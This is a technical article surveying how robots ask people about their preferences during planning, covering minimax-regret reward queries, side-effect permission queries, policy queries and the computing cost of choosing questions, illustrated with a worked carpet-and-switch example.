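# Asking people about their preferences in robot planning: the computing cost of questions and the use of a model of the person

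## How a robot learns preferences by asking, and what each question costs

Preference elicitation is the process by which a machine acting on someone's behalf asks questions to find out what that person wants. Robots need to learn preferences because they plan by searching for a course of action that scores well against a description of what counts as good, and that description usually starts with gaps. A household robot may know that it has to clean the kitchen but not whether it may move the furniture while doing so. It could infer the answer by watching the person for some weeks. Asking is faster, but the robot has to work out which question to ask, which can take far more computing than the chore itself, and the person has to stop and reply.

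Researchers have developed two broad kinds of method. In the first, the robot searches through possible questions using little more than a description of the task. In the second, it also uses a model of the person, such as how often people pick the wrong answer or what they believe the robot can do, to try to reduce the number of questions or the amount of computation.

### A carpet and a switch

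Much of this work describes the robot's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. For example, a robot in a hall might have to turn off a switch in the kitchen. It can walk straight across a carpet or take a side passage that is one step longer. This simplifies an example from *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018). The MDP lists the states (hall, carpet, two spots in the passage, kitchen, and an end state where nothing more happens), the actions available in each state, and the transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state. Here, pressing the switch has a reward of 10 and everything else has a reward of 0. A discount factor $\gamma$, here 0.9, multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay. The MDP also specifies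 the start state $s_0$, which here is the hall.

A policy is a rule that determines which action the robot takes in each state, and planning means finding the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Occupancy frequencies are a convenient way to describe a policy. The frequency $x(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. If the robot crosses the carpet, the frequency is 1 for the hall, 0.9 for the carpet and 0.81 for pressing the switch, so the policy is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If it goes round, it presses the switch one step later, so the frequency for pressing the switch drops to 0.729 and the policy is worth 7.29.

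Occupancy frequencies turn planning into a linear program (LP), an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, for which fast solvers exist. In the form that Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, give, with the requirement that frequencies cannot be negative written out, it is

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

subject to, for every state $s$,

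$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \delta(s,s_0) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\, T(s',a',s).$$

Here $\delta(s,s_0)$ is 1 for the start state and 0 for every other state. The constraint requires the robot to act in each state as often as it arrives there, where the start counts as one arrival and later arrivals are discounted.

A prohibition is then one more constraint. To keep the robot off the carpet, the planner sets $x(\text{carpet},a)=0$ for every action, which leaves the passage as the best route. Zhang and colleagues have their robot treat every feature of the house that the person has not mentioned as locked in this way until the person says otherwise. Permission to cross the carpet is worth 8.1 − 7.29 = 0.81 to the robot. If it thinks a yes and a no are equally likely, the question has an expected value of information of 0.405, which is how much better the robot expects its plan to be after hearing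 the answer. If the penalty for interrupting the person is greater than 0.405 on the same scale, the robot does better to take the passage without asking.

### What a robot can ask

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) gives three reasons not to ask a person to write down the whole reward function. People find it very hard to express their preferences as precise numbers, they would have to do so for every state and action, and they tend to confuse the immediate reward of a state with its usefulness for reaching other states. But the robot seldom needs precise numbers. Suppose the person minds a dirty carpet, so stepping on it earns −*c*. Crossing is now worth 8.1 − 0.9*c*, which is more than the passage is worth whenever *c* is below 0.9. The robot therefore only needs to know whether *c* is below 0.9, which it can learn from one yes-or-no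 question.

Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, avoid numbers altogether. They show the person two motions and ask which is better, on the grounds that people cannot reliably score a single motion. Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, do ask for an amount, but only for the difference between two conditions. The table gives an example of each main kind of question, worded to fit the carpet where possible.

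| Kind of question | Example | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on a reward | Is the reward for stepping on the carpet at least −0.9? | Regan and Boutilier |
| Permission for a side effect (a change that the task did not ask for and the person may not accept) | May I dirty the carpet? | Zhang and colleagues |
| Status of a state | Do I need to visit the kitchen? Do I need to avoid the carpet? | Mechergui and Sreedharan |
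| Choice between motions | Do you prefer path A or path B? | Biyik and colleagues |
| Choice between policies | Should I always go round, or go round only when my wheels are wet? | Regan and Boutilier, as an option for later work |
| Difference in value | What saving on electricity would make one degree warmer for an hour acceptable? | Perrault and Boutilier |

Some of these forms are harder for people to answer than others. Regan and Boutilier point out that comparing whole policies avoids confusing reward with usefulness, but such comparisons take a lot of thought. Comparisons of two paths may include irrelevant detail. Perrault and Boutilier object to asking people which action they would take, because people then have to weigh costs and consequences, which the machine was meant to do.

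### Questions, computing time and annoyance

Calling a query method slow can mean that it asks many questions, computes for a long time before each one, or tires the person answering. A method can have one of these problems without the others.

Researchers often count the questions a robot asks. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, for instance, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) aim to have the robot ask about as few side effects as possible before it either finds a safe policy or proves that there is none. Computing time also matters, because the person often has to wait while the robot computes. Biyik and colleagues report that participants in an earlier study of motion comparisons complained about this wait.

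A robot can often ask fewer questions if it does more computing. Perrault and Boutilier simulated a heating controller that considered asking one question an hour for 1,000 hours. A version that always asked took 0.3 seconds to pick its question. Another version asked only if the expected value of information exceeded the cost of bothering the resident. This took 2.0 seconds, because the program had to sample ten possible answers and solve a planning problem for each. It asked about 180 questions instead of 1,000, and the total cost of the questions, in the simulation's dollars, fell from $348 to $58.4. Because it learned less, it ran the heating slightly less well, but it still came out ahead once the cost of the questions was subtracted (892 against 664). Two seconds of computing an hour doesn't matter for a thermostat, but a person working through a series of comparisons would notice the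 delay.

The time a reply takes varies greatly with the people and the material. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018), people choosing between jobs answered about 15 pairwise questions a minute, and 8 to 10 when they had to rank or group the options. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) put pairwise questions to ten adults with paralysis, who watched videos of a kitchen robot and judged its speed, its distance from them and how often it notified them. Covering every pair would have taken 153 comparisons, the number that 18 options produce. Participants completed about 41 in the half hour allowed, or one every 44 seconds. At that pace, the full set would take nearly two hours. The same people filled in a questionnaire in 4 minutes 10 seconds and gave free spoken or written comments in 6 minutes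 16 seconds. The test put pairwise questions at a slight disadvantage because it did not select the most informative pairs. Shankar and colleagues think that even well-chosen pairs would be too demanding for these users, but they did not measure this.

*EgoAsk* (2026) compared three ways for a household robot to learn about someone's belongings: asking questions during the work, saving them for the end, or letting the person lead the teaching. Participants rated questions during the work the most interrupting, at 3.20, compared with 2.52 for teaching they led themselves and 2.28 for questions at the end. But when they led the teaching, they worried more about what they had left out.

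Some designers therefore assign a penalty to interrupting the person, which the robot weighs when deciding whether to ask. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the penalty is high just after a question and then falls linearly to a minimum, and the robot asks only if it expects to learn enough to outweigh it. *Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning* (Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick, 2021) makes the question a step in the plan with its own penalty. A robot tour guide, for example, asks whether a visitor likes the outdoors only if the answer could change the route enough to justify the interruption.

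An annoyance budget puts a ceiling on the total instead. Gucsi, Tarapore and colleagues (2020), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, simulated an office robot that had to learn, on a scale from 1 to 10, how much each worker wanted each task done in each time slot (emptying the bins between 12 and 2, say). Their formula comes from M. W. Fleming's doctoral thesis of 2004. Every question $q$ has a cost $c(q)$, and old questions fade, so the annoyance so far is

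$$A = \sum_q c(q)\,\beta^{e(q)},$$

where $e(q)$ is the number of questions asked since $q$ and $\beta$ is 0.95. The total bother is then

$$C = (10 - w) + \frac{1-\alpha^{A}}{1-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 1.26 - 0.05w,$$

where $w$ is the person's willingness to answer, from 0 to 10. Three questions of cost 1 make $A$ about 2.85. For the most willing worker the total comes to 2.3, for a middling one to 7.9, and for the least willing to 13.6, of which 10 falls due merely for interrupting at all.

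To use the budget well, the robot runs three different algorithms that fill in the unknown ratings from the known ones, and uses their disagreement to measure its uncertainty. It then finds the set of questions that covers the most uncertainty within the budget, asks the most useful one, and repeats the calculation with the new answer. This took 3 to 6 questions per worker, compared with 7 to 11 when the robot chose all the questions at once or at random. The estimates were also generally more accurate, except when the budget was tight. Asking fewer questions again takes more computing, because the robot has to solve the selection problem after every reply. All the workers were simulated and nobody measured their irritation, so the result is evidence that a robot can keep within a budget, but it doesn't show whether the budget matches what people feel.

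### Why choosing a question gets expensive

The number of possibilities grows quickly with the number of features. If the robot is unsure about *n* features of a house, such as carpets, doors and boxes, and may ask about *k* of them at once, it has *n*-choose-*k* possible questions, that is $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$. The person could divide all the features into allowed and forbidden in $2^n$ ways.

| Uncertain features | Questions about 2 features | Questions about 4 features | Patterns of permission |
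|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 210 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 4,845 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 435 | 27,405 | 1,073,741,824 |

The robot must also score each candidate question, which requires planning. A question about four features has 2⁴ = 16 possible replies, and each reply leaves the robot with different permissions and so with a different planning problem. For 20 features that makes 4,845 × 16 = 77,520 problems, which would take a little over two hours at a tenth of a second each. But many of these problems are repeats, because a reply matters only through the set of features it frees. Since 20 features contain just 6,196 sets of four or fewer, a program that stores its results would finish in about ten minutes. That is still a long wait for one question. A method that first plans for every pattern of permission would take about 29 hours for 20 features, as the last column of the table shows.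 Zhang and colleagues reduce this planning by ignoring features that no optimal plan would touch, but in the worst case it still doubles with each feature that remains.

The number of possible comparisons between motions grows more slowly. *N* candidate motions give *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 motions and 499,500 for 1,000. A robot can also score a pair by how far the reply would narrow its estimate of the reward function, without planning again for each possible reply. The difficulty is that a robot arm moves through continuous space, so it has no natural list of motions to compare. Biyik and colleagues say some earlier systems were extremely slow because they built each pair from scratch by numerical optimisation.

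The computation described above is for a single question, but the best question to ask now may depend on what the robot could ask next. Optimal querying is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Many systems therefore choose greedily, taking the question that looks best at the moment.

### Two models of the person

An answer model describes how a person with given preferences replies to a question, errors included. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) writes it as $P(q \mid Q, R)$, the probability of reply $q$ given the question $Q$ and the person's reward function $R$. For two motions A and B a common choice is

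$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{e^{R(\text{A})}}{e^{R(\text{A})}+e^{R(\text{B})}}.$$

If A is better by 3 units of reward, the person picks it 95% of the time. If A is better by only 0.1, they pick it 52% of the time, which is close to chance. An answer model helps the robot select questions by letting it predict that the reply to the second one would teach it almost nothing. One of the selection rules in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) weighs the information in a correct answer against the person's ability to give it with confidence. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot also makes an assumption, for each question, about which features the person will attend to. A method that takes every yes and no at face value assumes that people never err, which doesn't help it tell easy questions from hard ones.

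A belief model describes what the person thinks the task and the robot's abilities are, which may differ from the truth. In the carpet example, the person may believe that the door to the carpeted room is locked, so they expect the robot to use the passage and see no reason to mention the carpet. The robot therefore can't infer from their silence whether it may cross the carpet. No answer model would catch this, since the person hasn't answered anything wrongly. For this reason, Mechergui and Sreedharan's expectation alignment framework keeps two descriptions of the task, one for the robot and one for the person's beliefs.

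A query method is "model-based" if the robot computes with a model of the person. In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error, the term refers to a model of how actions change the world. All the MDP planners above are model-based in this second sense, because they take the transition probabilities as known.

A robot with a good model of the person may still need to ask questions. In *Goal Alignment* (2023), Mechergui and Sreedharan give the robot full access to the person's beliefs about the task, yet still treat keeping down the number of questions as the central computational challenge. Questions remain necessary because the beliefs reveal only the final state the person expects a plan to reach, and the real goal could be any part of that state. Biyik and colleagues also combine questions with a model, but theirs predicts how the person will answer and is used only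 to interpret replies. The methods differ in whether the robot uses such a model to search for its questions.

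## Asking for bounds on rewards: minimax regret in Markov decision processes

A robot that knows only a range for each reward must still choose a policy and decide which ranges are worth narrowing with a question. Regan and Boutilier, who first presented their method in 2009, use minimax regret for both decisions. Under this criterion, the robot picks the policy with the smallest worst-case loss compared with the policy that would be best if the rewards were known.

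To define it, let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of feasible reward functions, meaning those that fit everything the person has said so far. Let $f$ and $g$ be the occupancy frequencies of two policies. The value of the policy $f$ under a reward function $r$ is $r \cdot f$, the sum of reward times frequency over all state-action pairs. Then

$$R(f,r) = \max_{g}\,(r\cdot g - r\cdot f),$$

$$MR(f,\mathcal{R}) = \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}} R(f,r),$$

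$$MMR(\mathcal{R}) = \min_{f} MR(f,\mathcal{R}).$$

The regret $R(f,r)$ is the value the robot loses by following policy $f$ when $r$ is the true reward function. The maximum regret $MR(f,\mathcal{R})$ is the largest regret $f$ could have under any reward function in the feasible set $\mathcal{R}$. The minimax regret $MMR(\mathcal{R})$ is the lowest maximum regret that any policy achieves.

In the carpet example, the side passage is worth 7.29 and crossing the carpet is worth 8.1 − 0.9*c*, where *c* is how much the person minds a dirty carpet. Suppose *c* is either 0 or 3.

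| Policy | Value if *c* = 0 | Value if *c* = 3 | Regret if *c* = 0 | Regret if *c* = 3 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the carpet | 8.1 | 5.4 | 0 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Take the passage | 7.29 | 7.29 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

If the robot must commit to one route, it should take the passage, which has a maximum regret of 0.81. But Regan and Boutilier also allow policies that choose at random, which can lower the maximum regret. A robot that crosses with probability 0.3 has an expected regret of 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.567 if *c* is 0, and 0.3 × 1.89 = 0.567 if *c* is 3. Any other probability makes one of the two larger, so the minimax regret is 0.567. People may still not want a robot that dirties the carpet three times in ten. The minimax regret is the same if *c* can lie anywhere between 0 and 3, because the maximum regret always occurs at a corner of the feasible set.

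Most earlier work on imprecise MDPs used maximin, which picks the policy with the best worst-case value. Maximin can be very cautious. If *c* is either 0 or 0.91, crossing is worth 7.281 in the worst case, slightly less than the passage, so a maximin robot takes the passage. It gives up a possible gain of 0.81 to avoid a possible loss of 0.009. Under minimax regret, the robot crosses about 99 times in 100.

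### Computing the worst case

Regan and Boutilier treat the problem as a game. The robot picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent then picks the reward function and the rival policy that make the robot's loss as large as possible. As a linear program, the game is

$$\min_{f,\delta}\ \delta \quad \text{subject to}\quad r\cdot g - r\cdot f \le \delta \ \text{ for all } g \text{ and all } r\in\mathcal{R},$$

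together with the usual constraints on occupancy frequencies. The opponent only needs to consider the corners of $\mathcal{R}$, but if each of 50 rewards has its own lower and upper bound, there are $2^{50}$ corners, about a million billion.

The program therefore adds constraints only when it needs them, a technique called constraint generation. A master LP finds the best policy against the opponent's moves collected so far. A subproblem finds the opponent's best reply to that policy. If the reply causes more regret than the master LP calculated, the program adds it to the collection and solves the master LP again. Otherwise the policy is optimal.

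The carpet example takes three rounds. At the start there are no constraints, so the master LP may return any policy, say crossing, with an apparent regret of 0. The subproblem returns *c* = 3 and the passage, against which crossing loses 1.89. The master LP then switches to the passage, again with an apparent regret of 0, and the subproblem returns *c* = 0 and crossing, against which the passage loses 0.81. With both constraints, the master LP returns the mixture of 0.3 crossing and 0.7 passage. This mixture loses at most 0.567 for any *c* and any alternative policy, so the program stops.

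The master LP is little harder than ordinary planning. The subproblem is much harder, because the opponent chooses the rewards and the rival policy together and the objective multiplies one by the other. To avoid this product, Regan and Boutilier describe the rival policy by its value $V(s)$ in each state and the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ there. They add a variable $I_a(s)$, which is 1 if the rival policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 if it doesn't. The constraint

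$$V(s) \le Q(s,a) + M\,(1-I_a(s)),$$

where $M$ is a large number, ties $V(s)$ to the chosen action and has no effect for the others. The subproblem is now a mixed integer program (MIP), an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers.

The subproblem has one of these variables for every state-action pair. With 10 states and 5 actions that makes 50 variables, and the opponent has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 deterministic policies to choose from. A good solver has to search among these policies again in every round, though it doesn't try them all. Constraint generation usually needs few rounds, and Regan and Boutilier attribute the long computing time of each round entirely to the subproblem. In their tests the total time grew faster than linearly with the number of states, so they consider exact computation feasible only for small MDPs. However, the gap between the master LP and the subproblem shrinks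 quickly in the early rounds, so a program that stops early still has a useful estimate.

They also tried a faster version, the LP relaxation, which lets $I_a(s)$ take any value between 0 and 1. $V$ can then include part of the large number $M$, so the computed value is unreliable, but the reward function found with it is still feasible. The program keeps that reward function and solves an ordinary planning problem to find the robot's actual loss under it. On random MDPs, the average error in minimax regret was well under 10%, and the error in maximum regret did not grow with the number of states.

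The relaxation can miss the opponent's best reply, so the program may stop too soon, and its answer is only a lower bound on the minimax regret. A robot that stops asking questions once the computed regret is small enough could therefore stop while a larger loss is still possible.

### Choosing which bound to ask about

Regan and Boutilier's robot asks bound queries, "Is $r(s,a)$ at least $b$?", where $b$ is the midpoint of the reward's current range. Either answer halves the range. The question can take the form of a standard gamble, a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery, so the person doesn't have to think in numbers. If the person isn't sure, the robot can assume that the reward is close to $b$.

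If *c* lies between 0 and 3, the robot first asks whether the reward for stepping on the carpet is at least −1.5. If the answer is no, the passage is the better route. If the answer is yes, the minimax regret falls from 0.567 to 0.324, and the robot asks about −0.75. A second yes means that crossing the carpet is better, while a no leaves a regret of 0.108. The better route depends only on whether the reward is above or below −0.9, but the midpoint rule does not take this into account, so the robot may need several questions when one about −0.9 would be enough.

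With many uncertain rewards, the robot also has to decide which one to ask about. Regan and Boutilier compare two rules:

- Halve-largest-gap picks the state-action pair with the widest range, $\Delta(s,a)$.
- Current-solution multiplies each range by how often the robot's present policy $f$ or the opponent's policy $g$ uses the pair, and picks the pair with the largest value of $\max\{f(s,a)\Delta(s,a),\ g(s,a)\Delta(s,a)\}$.

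Suppose the house also has a room with a valuable rug, where the reward could be anything from −10 to 0, and neither policy enters it. Halve-largest-gap asks about the rug first. Current-solution gives the rug a score of 0 and the carpet a score of up to 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so it asks about the carpet.

Halve-largest-gap asks less useful questions than current-solution, but it takes less computation because it can choose every question without computing minimax regret. The robot needs the regret only to check whether it can stop asking, and Regan and Boutilier suggest checking after every few questions instead of every one. Current-solution relies on the occupancy frequencies, so it needs a new minimax-regret solution before each question.

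### What the experiments found

Regan and Boutilier tested both rules on 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, so each had 50 unknown rewards. A program answered every question correctly from a hidden reward function. With minimax regret and current-solution, the robot had a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. It had a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50, but needed the remaining questions to prove it.

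By the end, current-solution left 67.8% of the original uncertainty, measured by the total length of the ranges, while halve-largest-gap left 15.6%. Yet regret fell faster with current-solution, which asked nothing about most state-action pairs and up to eight questions about a few important ones.

They also ran both rules with maximin policies. Maximin was much faster to compute, because it only needs a pair of LPs. But minimax regret with current-solution led to lower regret. Except in the earliest stages, it also led to a better worst-case value, which is what maximin is meant to optimise. This is probably because it produced better questions.

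A larger test divided computing resources between two servers as demand changed. The MDP had 90 states and 10 actions, or 900 state-action pairs. With the LP relaxation, each regret computation took under 3 seconds. Minimax regret and true regret both fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered an average of about 106.5 different pairs, or 12% of the total. The maximin version with the same selection rule asked about just over 68% of the pairs. The minimax regret in this test is an estimate from below, but the true regret doesn't depend on the relaxation, so the result is still good evidence that the questions were well chosen.

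This is weaker evidence that the method would suit a person. The servers in this scenario answer by running simulations, whereas a person might get bored. At the speeds recorded in the studies of pairwise questions described earlier, a person would take between 7 and 73 minutes to answer 100 questions, and may well find questions about bounds harder than pairwise ones.

### Is the computation hard in principle?

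Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved in 2009 that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain. The problem is hard because regret is measured against the best policy in hindsight. The value of that policy is a convex function of the rewards, and maximising a convex function can mean checking a vast number of corners of the set of possible rewards. Maximin uses only a policy's worst-case value, without this comparison. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) gives a polynomial-time solution to the maximin problem when only the rewards are uncertain, provided that the set of possible rewards in each state is easy to optimise over.

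NP-hardness describes the worst case, and some versions of the problem are easy. If the robot considers only a short list of reward functions and may choose its actions at random, it can find the minimax regret by solving one LP with a constraint for each reward function. The carpet with two values of *c* is an example.

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove that optimizing minimax regret is NP-hard even for a finite list of MDPs and a single policy. However, their MDPs may differ in transition probabilities as well as rewards, and the policy must be deterministic. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also proves NP-hardness, but for uncertain transitions. Neither result shows that the problem is hard for a short list of reward functions.

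### Planning ahead for the opponent

The opponent's rival policy is always nondominated, meaning that it is the best policy for some feasible reward function. If the robot already has a list of all nondominated policies, it can replace the MIP with one small LP for each policy, which finds the reward function that favours that policy most. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, found that this took roughly a tenth as long as the MIP on MDPs with 3 to 7 states and 5 actions.

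The robot first has to find the list of nondominated policies. Regan and Boutilier's πWitness algorithm starts with one such policy and tries changing its action in one state at a time. For each change, it solves a linear program to look for a feasible reward function under which the changed policy beats every policy found so far. If there is one, it computes the best policy for that reward function and adds it to the list. The list is complete when no single change to any listed policy leads to an improvement.

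The number of states has little effect on the length of the list. When the reward depended on two yes-or-no features, the list averaged 3.5 policies with 4 states and 11.3 with 64. The number of unknown rewards has a much larger effect, as these averages for MDPs with 64 states show.

| Unknown reward values | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10 | 4.6 seconds |
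| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

πWitness runs in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and the length of the list. This doesn't contradict the NP-hardness result, because the list itself can be enormous. Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, builds on πWitness and finds nondominated policies without its LPs, but the robot still has to go through them.

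A partial list of policies is often enough. If its best policy is never more than ε worse than the best policy overall, the computed minimax regret is at most ε too low, and the resulting policy's maximum regret is within 2ε of the minimum. With 256 states and 6 unknown reward values, 500 policies brought the relative error below 2%. Finding them took under two hours, but the robot can do this before it meets the person. Each regret computation during the conversation then took under 0.4 seconds on average.

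The robot can also compute while the person thinks about an answer. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier have the program replace policies that the latest answer has ruled out with new ones. They tested this on a system that prompts people with dementia through a task such as washing their hands, where a caregiver would answer questions about 12 unknown reward values. To keep each regret computation within a second, the program could hold fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies. With a fixed list of policies, progress stalled after about 40 questions, with the regret bound at about 18% of its initial value. With ten seconds of updating during each reply, the robot found the optimal policy after about 60 questions. Updating also reduced the bound to 20% of its initial value after about 12 questions, compared with almost 35 for the fixed list.

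These numbers come from a simulated caregiver, and the ten seconds are assumed. Still, the test is strong evidence that much of the computing can happen when nobody is waiting for it. The method does less to reduce the number of questions, since 60 questions is about five for each unknown value.

### Asking the person to choose a policy

A robot that can ask only one question needs a good one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, give the robot a list of candidate reward functions with probabilities and let it offer the person $k$ options. The expected value of information of a question $q$ is

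$$EVOI(q) = \sum_{j} P(j)\,V^*_j - V^*,$$

where $P(j)$ is the probability of reply $j$, $V^*_j$ is the expected value of the best plan after that reply, and $V^*$ is the expected value of the best plan without asking. No question with $k$ replies has a higher value than the best choice between $k$ policies, so the robot can limit its search to policy queries. It can also skip replanning after each imagined reply and look for the set of policies that maximises

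$$\sum_r P(r)\,\max_{\pi\in q} V^{\pi}_r,$$

where $V^{\pi}_r$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under the reward function $r$. An earlier theorem by Viappiani and Boutilier guarantees that the best set by this measure also has the highest expected value of information.

There are far too many sets of policies to check, so the robot builds one greedily. It starts with the best policy for the average reward function, then adds the policy with the largest expected improvement over those already in the set, counting only the reward functions under which the new policy is better. If *c* is equally likely to be 0 or 3, the robot starts with the passage, worth 7.29. Crossing is better than the passage by 0.81 when *c* is 0, so adding crossing gains 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405, which is the value of asking.

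Each addition requires solving a MIP, but this MIP has one 0-or-1 variable per candidate reward function instead of one per state-action pair. With ten candidates it has ten such variables, however large the house is. In the worst case, the solving time still grows exponentially with the number of candidates, so the method works best when designers can narrow the person's possible preferences to a short list.

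Zhang and colleagues also guarantee that a greedy set of $k$ options achieves at least a fraction $1-((k-1)/k)^k$ of the best possible expected value, which is 75% for two options and about 63% for many. This guarantee alone doesn't show that a greedy question is worth asking, because the fraction is of the plan's total value, most of which may be available without asking. In the carpet example, the best question leads to an expected value of 7.695, and 75% of that is 5.77, less than the 7.29 the robot gets by taking the passage without asking.

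Because whole policies are hard to compare, Zhang and colleagues replace the policy query with a choice between short runs of behaviour that start in the same state. For each policy in the query, the robot picks a reward function under which that policy does best, and generates a run from the optimal policy for that reward function. It chooses the starting state expected to leave the least conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty that remains about the answer to the policy query once the person has chosen a run. To interpret the reply, the robot uses an answer model in which people always pick the run closest to what they would do themselves.

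In a simulated grid where a robot collected rocks, the greedy method found queries about as useful as the optimal one in much less time. It also took less time than drawing 50 random candidates and keeping the best. Random drawing did worst when one possible reward function gave its rocks a value of 5 and the others gave theirs 1, since it often missed the policy that collected the valuable rocks.

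When there were few options, the translated questions beat two existing methods for choosing runs. Those methods are designed to reduce the robot's overall uncertainty, even where this makes little difference to its plan. They were faster, though, and their disadvantage shrank as the number of options grew. If the robot could ask a series of questions, a method that ruled out about half the candidates each time could do better.

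Results from Lutz and colleagues indirectly support offering just a few policies. Their system prepares $k$ policies in advance and uses the best one once the true MDP is known, much as a robot would if the person always chose correctly. Across their benchmarks, going from one policy to two reduced worst-case regret the most, often to near zero. The year after their work on policy queries, Zhang, Durfee and Singh applied minimax regret to asking permission for side effects, in an algorithm called MMRQ-*k*.

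### Asking where the plan is uncertain

Another way to avoid a computationally heavy search for questions is to ask about the decision the planner is stuck on. *Preference-Guided Planning* (Das, Doppa and colleagues, 2018) does this with a system called PGPlanner, which uses a hierarchical task network to break a task into smaller ones until each is a single action. For example, building a house becomes building the foundation, the walls and the roof. The ways to break up a task are called methods, and when there are several, the planner has to choose one.

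PGPlanner simulates each method $m$ for a fixed number of steps and gives it the score

$$\hat{C}(m) = \frac{1}{D_m} + \frac{1}{L_m} + A_m.$$

Here $L_m$ is the length of the plan so far, $D_m$ is the number of unmet goals, and $A_m$ is the number of the expert's preferences for the method minus the number against it. The planner turns the scores into probabilities $p(m)$ proportional to $e^{\hat{C}(m)}$ and computes their entropy, $\sum_m p(m)\log(1/p(m))$. If the entropy is above 0.5, the planner asks the expert which methods to prefer or avoid.

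Suppose two methods lead to plans of 5 and 10 steps, each with 4 goals unmet. Their scores are 0.45 and 0.35, which gives probabilities of 52% and 48% and an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). The planner therefore asks the expert, even though one plan is twice as long. If the expert prefers the shorter plan and rejects the other, the preferred option's probability rises to 89% and the entropy falls to 0.34, so the planner continues. The expert can also give a general rule, such as putting blocks on the table whenever there is space, and the planner applies it wherever it fits.

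Choosing when to ask takes little extra computation here, because the planner already runs these simulations to choose a method. It neither compares possible questions nor makes a plan for every possible reply. Das and colleagues tested PGPlanner on 12 kinds of planning problem, with 10 or 20 problems of each kind and a limit of ten minutes. It solved more problems than planners that received all their preferences at the start, asked at random, or had no preferences, and its plans were the shortest on average. When a preference applied, it changed the planner's decision 86.88% of the time, compared with 77.17% for preferences given at the start. The difference was large for the card game Freecell (about 92% against 71%) but only one percentage point for three other problem types. PGPlanner had acquired 80% of its preferences by 60% of the way down the plan.

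These preferences are advice about how to find a short plan. The goal is known from the start, so the results don't show that the method can find out what a person wants. PGPlanner depends heavily on good advice, because a preference for one method and against another shifts their scores by 2, while a difference in plan length shifts them by at most 1. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes nearly optimal preferences. They also acted as the expert themselves, so someone less familiar with the planner might give less useful answers.

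## Asking which side effects are allowed: the MMRQ-k algorithm

A person who would struggle to put a bound on a reward may still find it easy to say whether a robot is allowed to move a box. Zhang and colleagues built MMRQ-*k* around such permissions. The robot may ask the person one question about up to *k* possible side effects, and the person says yes or no to each. In an example from their slides, the robot asks whether it may move box 1 or box 2, and the person allows it to move only box 1.

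The method describes the world by features, such as the robot's position, the state of each door and whether the carpet is clean. A feature is free if the robot knows it may change that feature, locked if the robot knows it must not, and unknown otherwise. The robot's position and the switch it has to turn off are free, because the task requires changing them. The robot treats unknown features as locked until the person says otherwise.

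The best policy under this rule is the safely-optimal policy, which changes no locked or unknown feature. The robot finds it by adding one constraint to the planning LP given earlier:

$$x(s,a)=0\quad\text{for every state } s\in S_{\text{changed}} \text{ and every action } a.$$

The set $S_{\text{changed}}$ contains every state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. The constraint forbids even temporary changes, so the robot may not open a locked door and close it again behind itself.

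Each state is a combination of feature values, so the LP grows quickly with the number of features. If the robot can be in 36 positions and the house has a switch and seven objects with two possible conditions each, there are 36 × 2 × 2⁷ = 9,216 states. Each additional object doubles that number. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single LP of this kind can be intractable for a large MDP.

### Finding the plans that could matter

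In Zhang and colleagues' example, the robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The house has a carpet, three boxes (b1, b2 and b3) and three doors (d1, d2 and d3), and the robot does not know which of them it may change. The fastest route crosses the carpet. On the next fastest, the robot goes through d1, which is already open, then moves b1 out of the way and opens d2. On a slightly slower route, it moves b2 instead of b1. On the slowest of the four, it goes around all the boxes but still has to open d2.

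Each of the seven unknown features could be free or locked, depending on the person's preferences, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns. A policy is dominating if it is the best under at least one pattern, and a feature is relevant if some dominating policy changes it. The robot never needs to ask about the other features.

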